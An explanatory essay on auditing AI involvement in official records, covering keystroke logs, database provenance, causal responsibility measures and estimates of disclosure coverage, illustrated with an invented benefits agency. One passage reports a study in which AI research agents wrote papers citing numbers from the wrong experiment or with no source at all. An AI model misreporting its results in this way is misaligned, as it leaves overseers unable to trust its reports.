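A full keystroke record would contain much more than an auditor needs. It could include a diagnosis that a doctor considered and rejected, an unkind remark deleted before saving, and every pause. A manager could use it to rank staff by speed, and a lawyer might demand it in a dispute. Saving the AI's output, the final text and the origin of each pasted passage would let auditors answer most questions about AI involvement with less surveillance. The organisation could also allow access only for audits and bar managers from using the records to assess performance.

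Review times are less intrusive but easy to misread. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues excluded messages when more than ten minutes passed between the clinician's last look at the message and the start of a reply, since the clinician had probably been interrupted or was doing something else. A clinician who knows that managers check for quick approvals can leave a draft open without reading it. Someone judged by the amount of editing can make cosmetic changes, as officers can to meet Draft One's minimum editing requirement.

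Close monitoring also gives people a reason to write elsewhere. An assessor could ask a chatbot on her own phone for a paragraph and type it into the claim, and the keystroke record would show only that she typed it. A steady pace with few corrections might suggest copying, but it wouldn't show whether she copied from the chatbot or from her own handwritten notes.

Even willing users leave gaps in the record. Xiao used Reactant to help write the paper about it, and the introduction's history has 62 saved versions. One is the starting text, and 38 came from AI requests. The other 23 are unbound, so the tool recorded that the text had changed but not whether someone had typed the new words or brought them in from another program.

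## How much of a record or decision can be attributed to AI

An auditor who has all the drafts, labels and log entries still has to decide what they prove about AI's part in a record. There are three different claims the auditor might want to make. In the invented benefit claim, where the agency pays only people with incomes under 1,300, they look like this:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
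|---|---|---|
| AI produced this value | The AI system entered the income of 1,240 | A label or log entry that the software made when it wrote the value |
| This value derives from AI output | A clerk copied the 1,240 into next year's review | An unbroken chain of recorded copies, from the AI system's entry to the review |
| The decision would have been different without AI | The agency would have denied the claim if a person had read the payslip | The rule behind the decision, and the figure a person would have entered |

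An AI system can produce a value in a record without affecting the decision. If it read the income figure correctly from a payslip, a clerk would have entered the same number and the decision would have been the same. A recommendation on a screen can change a decision without adding any value to the record. One step can also follow another without depending on it, which is why Wang and colleagues deliberately leave the order of events out of the relations in their provenance model.

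### Following a value through copies

Biologists had trouble tracing copied values long before AI. Experts build many of their curated databases by hand, often by copying entries from other databases and correcting them. *Provenance Management in Curated Databases* (Buneman, Chapman and Cheney, 2006) describes a biologist who notices a conflict between two entries a year after copying them. She can't remember where the odd one came from, and the source databases have changed since. She may have to throw the data away. Curators could note each source in an extra field, but this took time and the notes were often incomplete.

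Buneman and colleagues built an editor that records every insertion, deletion and copy as the user makes it. Each value has an address made up of its table, row and field. For the income figure, the log might contain these entries:

| Transaction | Operation | Location | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | Insert | Intake/8812/income | |
| 302 | Copy | Claims/20417/income | Intake/8812/income |
| 340 | Copy | Reviews/20417/income | Claims/20417/income |

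A second table records the time and user of each transaction. In this example, the AI system made transaction 301 and a clerk made 302 and 340. Starting from the review's income figure, an auditor can run a query called *Src* to find the transaction that first created it, 301. *Hist* finds the transactions that copied it to its present place, 302 and 340. The auditor learns that the figure came from AI output even though a clerk put it in the review. A third query, *Mod*, finds every transaction that created or changed anything under an address, so running it on the whole review would also return edits to the other fields.

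The simplest version of this log increased the time each update took by up to about 30%. Buneman and colleagues cut the increase to at most 6% by storing one entry for each group of copied values and only the net result of each transaction. Storing only the net result loses some history. If an assessor pastes in an AI-drafted sentence and then replaces it before saving, the log keeps only the replacement.

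Comparing saved versions shows what changed but not how someone made the change, so it can't replace the log. A reviewer sees the same 1,240 whether the clerk copied the number or worked it out from the payslip.

The log is only reliable if every change goes through the editor. If the clerk reads 1,240 on one screen and types it into another, the log records an insertion by the clerk, and *Src* can't trace the value back any further. Nor can a value be traced beyond the database if its source keeps no log. *HERITRACE* (2026) describes an editor for linked data that automatically records every creation, change, deletion and merge. For data older than the system, it can store a default source and a creation date, but an agency that installed such an editor today would still not know which of last year's values came from AI.

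Calculated values need different treatment because they are not copies. For example, a program might multiply the monthly income by 12 to get an annual figure of 14,880. Buneman and colleagues favour storing the formula with the addresses of its inputs, which would let the auditor trace the annual figure back to the AI system's entry.

### Which rows explain a result

People often see the contents of a database only through queries, such as a list of payments due. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, distinguish three ways to explain a query's result. Where-provenance identifies the cells from which the query copied a value. Why-provenance identifies the sets of rows that would each be enough to put an entry in the result. How-provenance adds the way the query combined those rows, for example whether it used one of them twice. The first two matter most for finding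 AI involvement. Suppose the agency produces its payment list with this query:

```
SELECT DISTINCT p.name, p.account
FROM   People p, Incomes i, Diagnoses d, Covered c
WHERE  i.person = p.id AND i.amount < 1300
  AND  d.person = p.id AND d.code = c.code
```

Clerks typed all the names and account numbers, so the where-provenance of everything on the list is human entries. An auditor who traced only the printed values would find no AI involvement. But the why-provenance also includes the row that the AI system wrote for the claimant in the income table. The claimant is on the list only because that row contains a figure under 1,300.

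Now suppose the claimant has two covered diagnoses, and the AI system corrected one (M45) while the assessor typed the other (M05). The why-provenance then contains two sets of rows, one with each diagnosis. Either set is enough, so the claimant would be on the list even without the AI system's correction.

The wording of a query can affect where-provenance without affecting the result. If the agency wants the diagnosis code on the list, a programmer can print it from the claimant's row (d.code) or from the table of covered diagnoses (c.code). The list is the same either way, but the printed M45 derives from the AI system's correction in the first case and from the agency's own table in the second. An auditor therefore needs both the query's text and its output. The smallest sufficient sets of rows are more dependable because they are the same for all equivalent queries.

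### A real number from the wrong source

Without a log of copies, an auditor might check a value by looking for it in the source document. Suppose the agency's rule uses gross pay, and the payslip shows gross pay of 1,420 and net pay of 1,240. If the income field contains 1,240, the auditor would find that number on the payslip and wrongly conclude that the field is correct.

AI research agents often make errors like this one. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers that agents had written about their own experiments, taken from a benchmark in which only 21 of 135 submissions passed an integrity check. Of the 256 numbers the team labelled by hand, 211 were reported results, and the right source did not support 53 of these. The agent's files did contain 47 of the 53, but those numbers belonged to another experiment, measure or run. The team found no source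 for the other six. After adjusting for how it had drawn the sample, the team found that misplaced numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones. One paper reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but in its files 1.57 appeared only as the time in seconds that a step had taken.

Checking only whether a number appears somewhere in the files catches few unsupported numbers, because that test accepted 87 to 95% of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the words around it in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly altered numbers and accepts the original only if it matches better than all of them. Of the 85 numbers it accepted, 78 were correctly sourced.

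The checker also failed to confirm many sound numbers. In two samples, people could trace 57% and 72% of the numbers it did not confirm, so an auditor who treated "not confirmed" as "false" would be wrong more than half the time. The findings come from a single benchmark, and both people who labelled the numbers were on the research team, so the share of misplaced numbers could be quite different in benefit claims. For the payslip, a log of copies would settle the question if the source address identified the line "net pay" and not just the document.

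### How much one field mattered to a decision

The obvious way to test whether a value changed a decision is to change the value and see if the decision changes too, but this test can miss causes. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the problem with an election in *Responsibility and Blame*. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, changing any one supporter's vote would change the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, changing a single vote would not, but it would be odd to conclude that none of the votes caused the win.

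Chockler and Halpern therefore count a vote as a cause if it would have been decisive after some changes to the other votes. Its degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. After an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more vote could reverse the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, k is 0 and each supporter's degree is 1.

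Suppose the agency also runs a second benefit, and denies it when at least two of three fields are adverse. The income is adverse if it is too high, the diagnosis if it is not on the agency's list, and the date of claim if it is past the deadline.

| Income | Diagnosis | Date | Decision | Responsibility of each adverse field for the denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | Adverse | Favourable | Denied | 1 |
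| Adverse | Adverse | Adverse | Denied | 1/2 |
| Adverse | Favourable | Favourable | Granted | No denial to explain |

If exactly two fields are adverse, changing the income alone would reverse the denial, so k is 0. If three are adverse, changing the income would still leave two, and the agency would still deny the claim. One other field would have to become favourable before changing the income could reverse the denial, so k is 1 and the degree is 1/2.

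These degrees add up to 2 when two fields are adverse and to 1.5 when three are, so they are not shares of a whole. An agency that described AI as "50% responsible" for a denial would mislead most readers.

The degree also applies to the adverse value, not to the use of AI. If the AI system correctly read a high income, the income may have a degree of 1 even though a clerk would have entered the same figure. So the auditor needs to know what value the field would have had without AI. For a misread payslip, this is easy to find out if the agency kept the payslip.

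AI may also have filled in several fields. Suppose it got both the income and the diagnosis wrong, and the claimant really did apply late. Each wrong value has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, yet correcting both would reverse the denial. If the auditor wants to judge the AI system as a whole, it makes more sense to treat its two errors as a single variable, which then has a degree of 1. The result therefore depends on the choice of variables, and Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the right choice may not be obvious.

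*The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) applies the measure to database rows. A row's degree depends on how many other rows would have to be removed before removing that row changed the result. On the payment list, the income row has a degree of 1. If the claimant has two covered diagnoses, each diagnosis row has a degree of 1/2, because the other would have to be removed first.

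Such a ranking is most useful when a result depends on many rows. Meliou and colleagues searched a film database for the genres of films by directors named Burton, expecting Tim Burton's fantasy and horror films. The results also included "Music" and "Musical", which together depended on 137 rows. For "Musical", the film *Sweeney Todd* and three different directors named Burton ranked highest, each with a degree of 1/3, which made it clear that the search had mixed up several people. The calculation becomes impractical for some queries on large databases, and *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) confirms that it is hard in general. But with three fields that can each be adverse or favourable, an auditor can check all eight combinations by hand.

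The measure requires the auditor to know all the relevant facts and the exact decision rule. For people who had to act without that knowledge, Chockler and Halpern define a second measure, the degree of blame. It is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. Suppose an assessor accepts an adverse income figure without opening the payslip, and thinks it equally likely that none, one or both of the other fields are adverse. The income's responsibility for a denial would be 0, 1 or 1/2 respectively, so her degree of blame is 1/2. A court might instead ask what she *should* have known, for example if the agency had warned staff about misread payslips. Neither measure includes her intentions or what else she could have done, so neither is enough to determine whether she acted wrongly.

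### Why a percentage of AI text does not help

A figure such as "70% AI-written" doesn't show which values in a benefit file AI produced, which later values derive from them, or which values the decision rule used. If an assessor decides to deny a claim and then has a language model write the letter, AI may have written 95% of the words without affecting the decision. In another file, AI's only change might be to wrongly replace the diagnosis code M45 with M54. That changes just two characters, but the claimant may lose the benefit as a result.

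The percentage of AI-written text in a file can be zero even when AI decided the matter. If an AI system recommends a denial and the assessor reads the recommendation and types "denied", the file contains no AI text. It would look the same if she had made up her mind before reading the recommendation. Asking her may not help, because people often remember an AI system's idea as their own. The auditor also can't rerun her judgement without the recommendation.

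The agency could collect better evidence during the work, for example by having assessors record a provisional decision before the software shows them the recommendation. The record would then include every change of mind, although assessors who know that advice is coming might put less thought into their first answer.

The agency could also hide the recommendation from assessors for a random selection of claims. If assessors denied 30% of claims with the recommendation and 24% without it, and the sample was large enough to rule out chance, the recommendation raised the denial rate by about six percentage points. The agency would not know which claims the recommendation had affected. It might also underestimate how many, since the recommendation could produce the same six-point rise by turning ten grants into denials and four denials into grants in every 100 claims.

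### What a missing mark means

Most audits will include many unmarked records, and how much an auditor can conclude from a missing mark depends on coverage, the share of AI-assisted records that are marked. Suppose AI helped with 400 of the 1,000 records in an archive. If coverage is 50%, 200 of those 400 are marked, and AI helped with 200 of the 800 unmarked records, or 25%. If coverage is 98%, AI helped with only eight of the 608 unmarked records, or about 1.3%.

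Both figures follow from the coverage formula given earlier, where p is now the share of records that AI helped with and c is the coverage:

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

When very little AI use is marked, a missing mark is almost no evidence that AI wasn't used. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) found that only 76 of 75,172 scientific papers published since 2023 disclosed AI help with the writing. It estimated one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use. If AI had helped with 40% of papers and one in 40 of those disclosed it, there would still be a 39% chance that AI had helped with a paper that had no disclosure. *AI and the research assistant* (2026), which found 1,167 disclosures among 16,300 economics working papers, likewise warns that a missing disclosure does not establish that the economists didn't use AI.

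*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research on an "implied truth effect", in which people find items without a warning more credible when other items carry one, even after someone has explained the labelling policy to them. An agency that labels half of its AI entries could therefore make the other half look more reliable than if it had labelled none.

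False marks complicate the calculation. They can come from forgery, or from a label that stays on a field after a person has replaced the value. Let f be the share of records without AI help that have a mark anyway. The chance that AI helped with an unmarked record becomes

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If AI helped with 40% of the records (p), half of those are marked (coverage), and 5% of the other records are marked by mistake (f), then AI helped with 26% of the unmarked records, close to the 25% without false marks. False marks have a larger effect on the marked records. In the archive of 1,000 records, there would be 200 true marks and 30 false ones, so 13% of the marks would be wrong. If AI had helped with only 20 of the 1,000 records, there would be ten true marks and 49 false ones, so 83% of the marks would be wrong.

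Standard wording can make a mark meaningless even if nobody intends to mislead. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found one identical disclosure statement in 95 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. If an agency printed such a statement on every record to be safe, it would mark all the records AI had edited, but also all those it hadn't, so an auditor couldn't learn anything about a particular record from the statement.

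### Estimating coverage with random checks

An auditor can't tell the coverage from the number of marks alone, as the disclosure rates in open-source projects showed, but can estimate it by investigating a random sample of the unmarked records. Suppose 2,000 of an archive's 10,000 records have a mark. The auditor draws 400 of the other 8,000 at random, compares each with saved drafts and the AI vendor's request log, and finds that AI helped with 100 of them, or 25%. That suggests about 2,000 of the 8,000 unmarked records were AI-assisted, so the marks cover 2,000 of about 4,000 AI-assisted records, or 50%. Allowing for sampling error, the range is about 46% to 55%.

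The 25% is useful on its own because it is the chance that AI helped with an unmarked record in this archive. The auditor gets it directly from the sample, without needing to know p or c.

Auditors can estimate how many marks are false by checking a sample of the marked records. If 5% are false, 1,900 of the 2,000 marks are true, and the coverage estimate falls slightly, to 49%.

Checks that miss AI help are a bigger problem. An assessor who used a chatbot on her own phone, for example, may have left nothing for the auditor to find. If the auditor's methods detect only half of the AI-assisted records in the sample, the true number among the 8,000 is about 4,000, and coverage is 33% instead of 50%. Treating the estimate as an upper limit on coverage is therefore safer.

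*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a way to estimate p, the share of AI text in an archive of prose, without deciding who wrote each record. Researchers collect texts that people wrote, have a model write similar ones, and measure how often each group uses particular words. They then find the mixture of the two groups that best matches the archive's word frequencies. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) applied this method to consumer complaints, job postings and press releases. In tests on mixtures with a known share of AI text, the error was below 3.3%.

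Suppose the method yields an estimate that AI wrote or heavily modified 30% of an agency's case notes, and 15% of the notes are correctly marked as AI-assisted. Coverage is then about 50%, or 45 to 56% if the estimate of AI use is off by 3.3 percentage points. The two figures may not be quite comparable, because a mark can also cover light help that leaves few signs in the wording. The method doesn't work for single values such as an income or a diagnosis code.

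Older records can provide a baseline for estimating AI use in later ones. *The New Pro Se* (2026) looked for features typical of AI writing in complaints that people without lawyers filed in US federal courts. Some complaints filed before generative AI was publicly available also had these features, so the study subtracted their share from the later figure. It found a net rise of 13.9% among complaints not written on standard forms. The study does not claim to prove that AI wrote any particular complaint. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) reports a pilot that used an AI-text detector on government documents, so similar estimates for official records are at least feasible.

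A single coverage figure can hide large differences within an archive. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosures in 3.7% of engineering articles from 2025, concentrated at one publisher, Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration. In the benefits agency, coverage might be almost complete for the claims system's own AI and zero for text that assessors paste in from elsewhere. The auditor should sample each office and each way that text enters the system separately. If one assessor in an office of 20 pastes all her notes from a chatbot and marks none of them, the office could still have 95% coverage, but the auditor could not infer from the missing marks that she wrote her notes without AI.
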